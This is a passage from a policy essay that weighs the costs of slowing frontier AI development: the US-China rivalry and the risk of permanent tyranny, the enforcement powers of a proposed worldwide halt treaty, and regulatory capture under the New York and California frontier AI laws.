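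He also objects to treating national power as if it depended only on AI models. Somebody has to mine the minerals for the drones Amodei describes, build the factories, train the engineers and move the aircraft to where the fighting is. Very capable AI might design and run the factories, which weakens this objection, but building them would still take time. China is strong in these areas. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes the United States as ahead in software and large models and China as ahead in "physical AI," such as robotics. China's industrial strength would therefore make a Chinese lead in models more dangerous, and an American lead less decisive than Washington hopes.

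The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a fairly close historical test of whether a technological lead gives a country a decisive advantage. The United States could not stop the Soviet Union from controlling Eastern Europe or building its own bomb. Someone who believes in decisive advantage can fairly answer that the Americans had few bombs and chose not to use them as a threat, and that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, cannot help build better versions of themselves. But several countries now have nuclear weapons, and the country leading in AI would have to disable them with near certainty before it could dictate terms. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of disabling a large arsenal would still risk losing its own cities.

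The current lead has not been decisive. American companies have been ahead since 2023, and China has not had to submit to anything. Defenders of the claim have to argue that models have been too weak so far and that a lead will matter once they are more capable. They may be right. Qian notes that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would make it safe to slow down. She found that the implicit answer was always "the larger, the better," and a policy with that aim never treats any lead as large enough.

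In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, found little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate the world. Its plans gave more weight to using AI across the economy. Brookings likewise argues that the word "race" obscures the differences between American and Chinese strategies. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, argues that Anthropic and Amodei treat their beliefs about China as articles of faith and do not weigh the evidence against them.

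Ó hÉigeartaigh's point is a reason to think China is less likely to seek domination, and it makes an agreement easier to imagine, but it does not show what China would do with a large lead. Intentions can change quickly, and a government that gained decisive power by accident might still use it.

### Whether that power could become permanent

In "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter published in 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan tried to explain why dictatorships have so far not proved permanent. He considered succession the main weakness. A committed founder keeps a totalitarian state strict, but after the founder dies, the next leaders tend to care more about a comfortable life than about the original ideal. The Soviet Union softened after Stalin, and China after Mao. Freer countries abroad also weakened these regimes, because officials could see that those countries were richer.

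Caplan feared that technology could remove the first weakness, by extending leaders' lives or identifying disloyal successors, and that a world government would remove the second. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a worldwide totalitarian state would emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries never fell, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. These are one economist's guesses, but they show how much he thought the risk depended on whether rival countries survived.

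In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that human-level AI could make a regime last for millions of years, because it would deal with each of the things that have ended regimes before.

AI could help an authoritarian regime survive changes of leadership, because software does not age. The regime could store its goals digitally, keep copies in many places, and compare them to detect and correct errors. Written constitutions have always needed someone to interpret them, and interpretations drift as judges die and attitudes change. An AI system could do the interpreting, and the regime could restore it to its original state whenever its judgement began to shift.

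A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and any of them can change sides, as the Romanian army did in December 1989. Such defections have brought down rulers who seemed secure. AI systems that reliably obeyed would do the same jobs and would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

AI would make revolts against an authoritarian state harder, since machines could watch everyone all the time. Ordinary people have had some power over even very harsh governments because those governments needed their work and taxes. If machines did all the work, a general strike would not hurt the rulers.

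The remaining threat to such a state is rivals abroad, and this part of the argument depends on the argument about decisive power. The very long-lived institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe has enough of the world's economic and military power behind it to defend itself against everyone else. They do not claim that any single authoritarian country with good AI would last forever. A China that dominated Asia but faced an armed and prosperous rival across the Pacific would not meet their condition.

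The argument also depends on the regime's AI doing what the regime wants. If the Chinese government built a powerful system without solving misalignment, it would lose control along with everybody else. That outcome belongs under L, the loss from an AI catastrophe, and critics of caution cannot count it again under M, the loss that caution causes. Amodei warns both that Chinese projects would be reckless and that they would win wars, but these are different futures, and only the second leads to permanent tyranny.

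*AGI and Lock-In* gives good reason to think a permanent dictatorship may be technically possible. The mechanisms it describes would work just as well for a small group in Washington or San Francisco as for one in Beijing.

### Whether going faster prevents it

A country could accept the preceding arguments and still make matters worse by racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, shows how, using a mathematical model of several teams trying to build advanced AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, and taking less care makes it faster. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the less careful it was, the greater the chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

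In this model, the danger rises as more teams take part and as they become more hostile to one another. It can also rise when teams know how capable their rivals are, because a team has the strongest reason to neglect safety when it knows a rival is about level with it, and less to gain from doing so when it is unsure. The common belief in Washington that China is only months behind creates conditions close to the worst in the model.

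In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that the race would defeat its own purpose. Supporters of a race usually think superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power. If they are right, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a technology this powerful is more likely to escape its makers' control if it is built in a hurry. If the makers do keep control, a few officials or executives will hold power that no election or court can check, and the country may lose the freedoms it was racing to protect.

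War is a plausible danger. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that China might move against Taiwan, or sabotage American AI projects, if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Shortly before Amodei's essay appeared, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, said that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance," according to NDTV Profit, though he was not speaking for the government. Bessent likewise says that the United States could not accept a Chinese victory in AI.

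Trump has written that the only AI safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart" president, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. That does little to reassure people who worry about one person controlling superintelligence.

None of this proves that the leader should slow down. If a rival will race whatever happens, a careful country that falls behind lets a careless one determine the outcome. A small calculation with invented figures shows what the choice depends on.

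Suppose that racing brings a 20 per cent chance that AI escapes human control, and that pacing would cut this to 10 per cent. Suppose also that, if people do keep control, pacing raises an authoritarian state's chance of winning from 10 to 25 per cent.

| | AI escapes control | People keep control and an authoritarian state wins |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 8% |
| Pace | 10% | 22.5% |

Pacing lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and raises the chance of an authoritarian victory by 14.5 points. It is the better choice if an authoritarian victory is less than about 70 per cent as bad as a loss of control. But not every victory would lead to permanent tyranny. If one in three did, pacing would raise the chance of permanent tyranny by less than five points, and would be the better choice even if such a tyranny were twice as bad as a loss of control (leaving aside the harm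 from temporary victories).

The answer depends on the estimates used. Someone who thinks the risk of losing control is 1 per cent, and that slowing development would hardly change it, should prefer to race. Trump, who calls an AI takeover a hoax, is consistent on this point. Amodei's position is harder to hold because he believes in both dangers, losing control of AI and losing the lead to an authoritarian state. It also works only if the lead is long enough to allow a slowdown.

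### How China has answered

Bessent's statement that China would not pause is a prediction, and no American offer has tested it. Chinese commentators attacked Amodei's September plan mainly for its treatment of China. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang called it contradictory because Amodei admits that a global slowdown needs Chinese cooperation but wants to cut off China's chips and widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have strong reasons to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. Both men spoke to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, and Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, relayed their remarks in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). The *Global Times* itself accused Amodei of trying to "uphold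 Washington's monopolistic hegemony," as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Xiang rightly points out that export controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but also give China a reason to distrust any proposal to slow down together. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer, which is to seek only agreements that either have strong verification or are narrow enough that cheating would give no overwhelming military advantage.

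In a modest step of this sort, Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In November, Bessent announced that a wider dialogue would cover ways to test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side has promised to slow development. The dialogue shows that China will discuss shared risks with a rival, but it gives little evidence of whether China would accept limits on its own progress.

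### How permanent the loss would be

"Losing to China" can mean at least three things, and the four questions about irreversibility give different answers for each.

The mildest outcome is that Chinese models become the best in the world. The United States could recover from this. It would still have its companies, chips and researchers, and as the follower it could learn from the leader, unless Chinese labs stopped publishing their models. The gap between the two countries has already varied between four and 14 months since 2023. Recovery might take a year or two and a great deal of money. Its losses in the meantime would be partial, mostly in sales and influence.

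A worse possibility is that China uses a long lead to dominate other countries for a generation or more. Many people living under that domination would lose things that no later government could give back, and some would lose their lives. Their countries' loss would be temporary, though, because they and their allies would still be able to resist. Eastern Europe regained its independence after more than 40 years under Soviet control.

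Only a worldwide regime secured by obedient AI would be as irreversible as extinction. The loss might be less than total, because lives under it could contain some good, and how much would depend on the regime. But such a regime would still be an existential catastrophe, so M could come close to L.

The argument's weak point is the probability, q. For that ending to happen, a slowdown would have to use up the American lead even though it also slows Chinese labs. China would then have to build a much larger lead of its own with fewer chips, solve alignment, overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and choose to rule them forever. A long halt by the United States alone would raise the chance of this more than any other policy under discussion. Testing rules that slow development by 1 or 2 per cent would hardly change it.

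## The powers needed to enforce a halt

A halt in one country lets the others catch up, so most people who want a lasting halt want a worldwide one. Critics fear that the authority needed to stop everybody might turn oppressive and stay that way. Short calls for a ban rarely specify the powers needed to enforce it, which makes the criticism hard to check.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under its 15 articles, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly lasting decades, until somebody knew how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

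### What each level of enforcement requires

Reporting requirements need the least power to enforce. MIRI's draft covers much smaller training runs than the California and New York laws and requires more of developers. They would have to report any training run above 10²² operations, one ten-thousandth of the California threshold, and show inspectors their code and data. The run could not start until American and Chinese inspectors on the premises had both approved it in writing. Since the rule covers every member country, a laboratory in Paris would also need American and Chinese approval. Training above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, would be illegal.

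To verify that nobody is training in secret, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and place it under monitoring. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares it to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Owners could keep their chips but would need approval to move them. Inspectors and cameras would monitor what the chips were doing, and any data centre they could not verify would have to power down. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 such chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

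For inspections abroad, the draft uses the "challenge inspection" from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member could request a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But an executive council would have to approve each visit unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block a visit to its own territory. The draft relies on satellites, spies and whistleblowers to make up for this.

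The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, though research on uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in their organisations. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, but some 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but accept it as necessary here. They cite a 1946 American law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech.

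The last level is force. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, or there was no time for them, any member with credible evidence that a facility was being used to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or bomb it. Under the draft, unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Countries that never joined would be legitimate targets, as would any country that left, even if it had given a year's notice and surrendered or disabled its large chip clusters. The draft forbids annexation and regime change, and the council would review each attack. Abecassis, one of the draft's co-authors, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition.

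### Why enforcement gets harder with time

Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. To keep catching the same models, inspectors would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips just as fast. A limit of 16 H100 chips would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a fifth of a chip after four. Some home computers would exceed that, since MIRI puts an H100 at only three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware.

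The research ban would restrict thousands of researchers so that governments do not have to monitor millions of home computer owners. Scher and colleagues do not want such monitoring and doubt that it is possible. If the ban failed to stop the research, governments would have to extend surveillance to home computers or accept that the treaty no longer worked. A single discovery could force that choice. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven.

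Enforcement also gets harder the longer a treaty is delayed. The draft relies mainly on monitoring training, on the assumption that the models of 2025 were too weak to do much AI research. Once models can do such research, inspectors also have to monitor what people use them for, which is far more intrusive. Amodei's warning about AI systems that help to build their successors suggests this point is close, if it has not already passed.

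Chips also keep getting more plentiful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rival countries could sustain a voluntary pause when one is six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader, because it gains less from the leader's ideas as the gap narrows. But in the model, computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later goes faster. This leaves the leader less time to respond, even though neither country's position has visibly changed.

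Gan measures monitoring by how many times a month, on average, it would detect a secret project. It has to be intense enough to make cheating a bad bet:

monitoring needed = 0.383 ÷ months available to respond

The 0.383 figure reflects how tempting cheating is under the payoffs Gan assumes. Each country will also spend no more on monitoring than it gains from the pause, and in this example that funds about 0.056 detections a month.

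| Months into the pause | Months available to respond | Monitoring needed | Most that countries will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 |

In Gan's model, the two sides can sustain the pause until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, they could sustain it until month 31.8, the last date the model covers. If it cost twice as much, they would never agree to pause. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The MIRI draft would also let the council cap chip production, which should make the pause in Gan's model last longer but would give the council another power.

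In this model, countries stop cooperating when monitoring becomes too expensive. A voluntary pause of this kind is therefore more likely to collapse than to lead to tyranny. The risk of tyranny would come from an authority that could force countries to remain in the pause.

People who fear extinction would have reason to want such an authority. The monitoring that Gan's countries need at the start has only a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret project in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but MIRI believes that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. Raising the chance of detection in time to 90 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, about three and a half times what either country would pay for.

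### The regulator as a single point of failure

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists 14 ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. In one, governments build a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause, and the future then "shifts in a more totalitarian direction." He worries more about a worldwide ban, whose enforcement could eventually lead to a global totalitarian system, than about a leading company slowing down by itself. Such a slowdown needs no enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. Loose enforcement of a ban, however, would leave AI development to secret projects and the least cooperative states.

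Bostrom speaks only of "some risk" and gives no probability. *AI pause will likely backfire* goes further, arguing that enforcement would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

The economist Robin Hanson points out that a fast-growing number of countries, companies and other organisations can make, buy or rent powerful AI. He also sees little reason to expect dramatic progress in controlling AI, which weakens the case for buying time. His conclusion depends partly on values that many people would reject. He thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon, and that a successful AI civilisation would be worth a great deal even with no humans in it. Anyone who agrees will assign a low value to L, the loss from an AI catastrophe, and accept very little risk of tyranny to prevent it.

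Some critics argue that nobody aligns the regulator, so a powerful agency, like a misaligned AI, might pursue aims its makers never intended. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* contrasts a committee with "world compute", roughly the competition among everyone who has computing power. It argues that competition is the better option, without claiming that it is safe. When one company makes a foolish decision, its rivals can do better, but a sole regulator is a single point of failure, so everybody has to live with its foolish decisions.

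The MIRI draft gives each member of its executive council a veto. This would protect Americans from the Chinese government and Chinese people from the American government, but it would do little for anyone else if the two governments agreed. Members outside the council could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. The draft also allows less intrusive inspection of sensitive sites, including military ones, so a government might shut down its civilian laboratories and continue their work in secret at the sensitive sites.

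Still, competition corrects mistakes only when people survive them. If one careless company could cause a catastrophe for everybody, safety depends on every company being careful.

### What arms inspections suggest

Inspectors have policed dangerous technologies for decades without becoming governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Countries have declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them.

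When arms control has failed, it has usually been because it was too weak. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that AI controls would probably have a similar weakness, because Washington is unlikely to accept a freeze it could not verify in China and Beijing is unlikely to pause while American companies are ahead.

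The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly reassuring. The world has survived four countries getting them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. Those enforcing such a ban would always have a reason to ask for more power. Nuclear weapons also require materials that have stayed scarce, while the amount of computing needed to build an AI model of a given capability keeps falling.

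Supporters can fairly reply that monitoring chips is narrower than monitoring people. Few individuals own 16 H100s, and one Taiwanese company makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. With 2025 methods, slow connections between chips would prevent large-scale training but let companies run existing models. Inspectors could check those connections without reading anyone's messages. This defence does not apply to the research ban, which limits what people may study and publish.

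Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but they expect worse without the treaty. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Unchecked AI could also give governments far better tools for surveillance than any chip register. This reply is less convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is far off, since the treaty's powers would exist from the first day.

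An effective halt would also deny a would-be tyrant the technology most likely to make tyranny permanent. Without advanced AI, an oppressive enforcement agency would still depend on soldiers and officials, who can change sides. Existing models would help the agency spy on them but could not replace them. The worst case is a government that enforces the ban on everyone else while exempting itself.

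### Which powers people could take back

A legislature can repeal a reporting law quickly and easily, and voters remain free to demand repeal. Companies lose only some money and secrecy while the law is in force. A short pause agreed between the United States and China, with inspectors checking that the largest data centres are idle, would be almost as easy to end. Bostrom mentions such a pause as a possible compromise. National chip tracking leaves behind an agency and a register of owners, but a later government could abolish both.

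Under the full MIRI treaty, some countries could reverse a halt more easily than others. The United States or China could leave because nobody could safely use force to stop them, though each might then need years to rebuild its research and chip supply. A smaller country would have to give up its large chip clusters and would risk attack if it tried to resume development, so its recovery would depend on the US and Chinese governments. It would lose a field of research and whatever benefits more advanced AI would have brought, but its people could keep their elections, their courts and the AI they already had.

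Only a worldwide dictatorship that grew out of the treaty would be as irreversible as extinction. To create one, the United States and China would have to cooperate for decades, or one would have to subdue the other. The two governments, or the victor, would have to turn powers over data centres into control of whole populations, and then build for themselves the AI they had forbidden to everyone else. No arms inspectorate has come close to this, so the risk is probably low, though nobody has a good way to estimate it. The research ban and the right to attack increase it most, and governments would rely on both more as dangerous training became cheaper.

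## Rules that protect the largest AI companies

Many critics of AI safety laws fear regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they govern instead of the public. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture happens because an industry has more money than the public and more reason to influence the rules. AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

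### How safety rules could entrench today's leaders

Critics of precautionary AI policy fear that large AI companies will help write the rules, perhaps in good faith, since officials need their technical knowledge. The rules would then cost every developer about the same amount, which would be hardest on small ones. Some startups would close or never open. Some developers of open-weight models would also drop out, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model once strangers have downloaded it, so a rule requiring this would amount to a ban. The remaining companies would gain customers and money, and could spend some of the money on keeping the rules in place.

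Some evidence supports the beginning of this sequence. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found that participants in the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024 overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), notes that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and makes the practice compulsory for large developers. Such a law requires little extra of the leading companies, but a legislature that simply wanted a workable rule might well copy existing practice too.

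### The weight of a fixed cost

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year in audits, lawyers and staff. The last column shows the effect of exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0 |
| $500 million | 1% | 0 |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

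Without the exemption, the smallest company pays 5,000 times as large a share of its revenue as the biggest one. The exemption limits that share to 1 per cent, which is the cost of compliance divided by the revenue threshold. That would hardly stop a company from growing past the threshold. If the law instead required an approval process costing $100 million a year, a company just over the threshold would pay 20 per cent of its revenue, and the exemption would offer much less protection.

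Separate state laws can multiply the cost. Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, counted more than 900 AI bills across the country in the first three months of 2025. He warned that a patchwork of such laws could devastate smaller firms and open-source developers. If ten states each imposed a $5 million cost, a company just above the threshold would pay 10 per cent of its revenue.

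Revenue is a poor guide to what an AI startup can afford, though, because many startups live on investors' money. The cost of training a model may be a better comparison. The New York and California laws begin to apply at 10²⁶ operations, which would cost roughly $140 million on Nvidia's H100 chips, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. An extra $5 million would add about 4 per cent to that. A company with $10 million in revenue and no rich backers could not afford to train a model large enough to come under either law.

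### The charge against Anthropic

The best-known accuser is David Sacks, who wrote in October 2025, while White House AI czar, that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming startups.

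When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sacks told him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to go ahead. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that their companies had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and needed nobody's permission to slow down. He objected to their other proposals. He said they wanted antitrust law suspended so that they could "form a cartel", an approval process that would override product liability, and evaluators to police competitors that were not even at the frontier. He considered one of the evaluators, METR, too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

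Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei outlined his proposed law in November. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* as saying that the law's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. They also report safety advocates' usual answer that small models carry risks too, especially when anyone can download and alter them.

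The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, published in October 2026, explains why large companies might want a slowdown for its own sake. Frontier developers spend enormous sums on training, and none can safely cut back while its rivals keep spending. If they all slowed down together, like a cartel whose members agree to limit competition, they could all save money.

The American Conservative argues that railway cartels lobbied for published rates because these exposed members that cheated by giving secret discounts. On this view, Amodei's embedded evaluators would likewise help AI companies watch one another. The article also describes a plan that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. The plan would have let trade associations keep prices high, yet it exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees, so an exemption for small firms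 doesn't prove that a scheme is harmless.

This is a good reason to be careful with the "narrow waiver" from antitrust law that Amodei wants for conversations about safety. The inspectors who verify a safety agreement could also verify an agreement to restrict competition. A waiver that covered only test methods and incident reports would make collusion harder than one that let companies negotiate how fast each develops new models.

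The cartel theory has trouble accounting for companies outside the agreement. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) calls Meta the competitor most exposed to regulation and puts its open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders slowed to 70 per cent of their former speed and Meta did not slow, Meta would catch up in about 13 months (4 ÷ 0.3). A voluntary slowdown would therefore weaken the leaders' position. To keep it, they would need a law that also slowed Meta, and Amodei wants a law that covers every American frontier company. The charge of capture is more plausible against that law than against a voluntary slowdown.

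Another test of the theory is whether large companies have asked for these rules. Anthropic was the only major AI company that publicly backed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. If the law favored incumbents, one would expect more of them to have wanted it. But this evidence is weaker than it was in 2025, because Altman and Elon Musk have since backed Amodei's call for pacing.

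Some people who favour regulation also distrust Amodei's version. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf's main worry is who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may be reluctant to offend a future employer. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. He proposes a regulator with its own legal powers, but Sacks fears any such agency.

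Townhall suggests relying more on product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its products cause. This would be fairer to small firms, because audits cost a startup as much as a large company, whereas liability grows with the harm a company does. Liability would work well for ordinary harms but badly for catastrophes, because a startup worth $10 million cannot pay for $1 billion in damage, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

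### What the New York and California laws require

Amodei responded to this charge in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. In his post, a copy of which is kept by The Code, Amodei adds that fair institutions can spread power more widely. He compares them to courts, which he says may seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than a mob would.

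The state laws mostly support him. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds as SB 53. The first is 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The second is revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliated companies, so a large company cannot escape the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

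| Developer | Main duties under both laws |
|---|---|
| No model above 10²⁶ operations | None, whatever its revenue |
| A model above 10²⁶, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| A model above 10²⁶, revenue above $500 million | All of these, plus publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, and report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |

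New York also charges large developers proportional shares of the running costs of the office that oversees them. Its fines apply only to large developers and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

An earlier version of the New York law was harder on startups. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on computing in all, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. That definition would have covered a startup that had raised a lot of money but had no revenue. The governor signed the change to a revenue test in March 2026.

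The same amendment also helped the largest companies by lowering the maximum fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that these had been $10 million and $30 million. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

Frazier (2026) points out in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them. One possible reason is that customers treat compliance with the rules for large developers as a mark of quality. A bank choosing between two models might prefer the one whose maker has published a safety framework and hired outside assessors, even if the law requires neither of the smaller company.

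The rules could also change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's financial regulator has broad authority to write further rules, and companies will try to influence them. California's technology department must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The California legislature has said that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

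That day may come fairly soon. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If it continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and at the same chip prices its training cost would fall from $140 million to about $5 million. If a legislature lowered the threshold to keep covering such models, the rules would also apply to much smaller developers, and a $5 million compliance cost would double their cost of entering the market. The exemption that now protects startups is therefore hard to keep if the aim is to control dangerous capabilities wherever they appear.

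### Capture that weakens the rules

Large companies can also capture a regulator by persuading it to do very little. For a 2024 study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said companies can get what they want through agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss.

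The seventeen interviews record what informed people feared in 2024, before any of the laws above existed. They don't measure how often capture happens, but they are a reminder that a company can profit from a weak law as well as from one that burdens its rivals. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, concedes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers. If industry influence explains New York's cut in fines at all, the cut looks more like this kind of influence than like a barrier to entry.

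### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best measurements of how a technology law affects competition come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts what companies may do with personal data. Regulators began to enforce it on May 25, 2018.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018, they recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used when visited through a connection that appeared to be in France. One week after GDPR enforcement began, websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers on average. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, with Google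 and Facebook gaining the most.

Concentration did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, so websites, rather than their visitors, were responsible for the change. A website owner who must answer for suppliers' behaviour may feel safer with a well-known supplier. This matters for AI because the bank in the example above might reason the same way.

By the end of 2018, after about seven months, the number of ties and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. But in advertising, the part of the market that regulators had criticised most, concentration rose by 25 per cent in the first week and was still 6 per cent higher at the end of the year.

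Opponents of regulation can fairly object that the market may have recovered only because officials enforced the law so little. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020. In May, websites may have dropped suppliers out of fear, then gone back to them when no fines followed. The industry was also growing before the law, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to show how much of the recovery came from that growth. They trust their figures for the first weeks more than those for the end of the year.

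The results for mobile apps were worse. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that half as many new ones arrived in the following quarters. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40 per cent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, so the law seems to have kept out some good products, even if many of the missing apps were worthless or intrusive.

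Janßen and colleagues also built a long-run model of the market, which predicts that the law lowers both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. Their data stop in 2019, so they cannot show whether entry recovered later. A market can also regain its old level of competition without getting back the products that nobody made in the meantime.

The GDPR applies to small app developers as well as large companies, while the New York and California laws put their main duties on a handful of companies. The European results therefore count more against broad AI rules, such as required approval for every model, than against the two state laws.

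### Concentration without regulation

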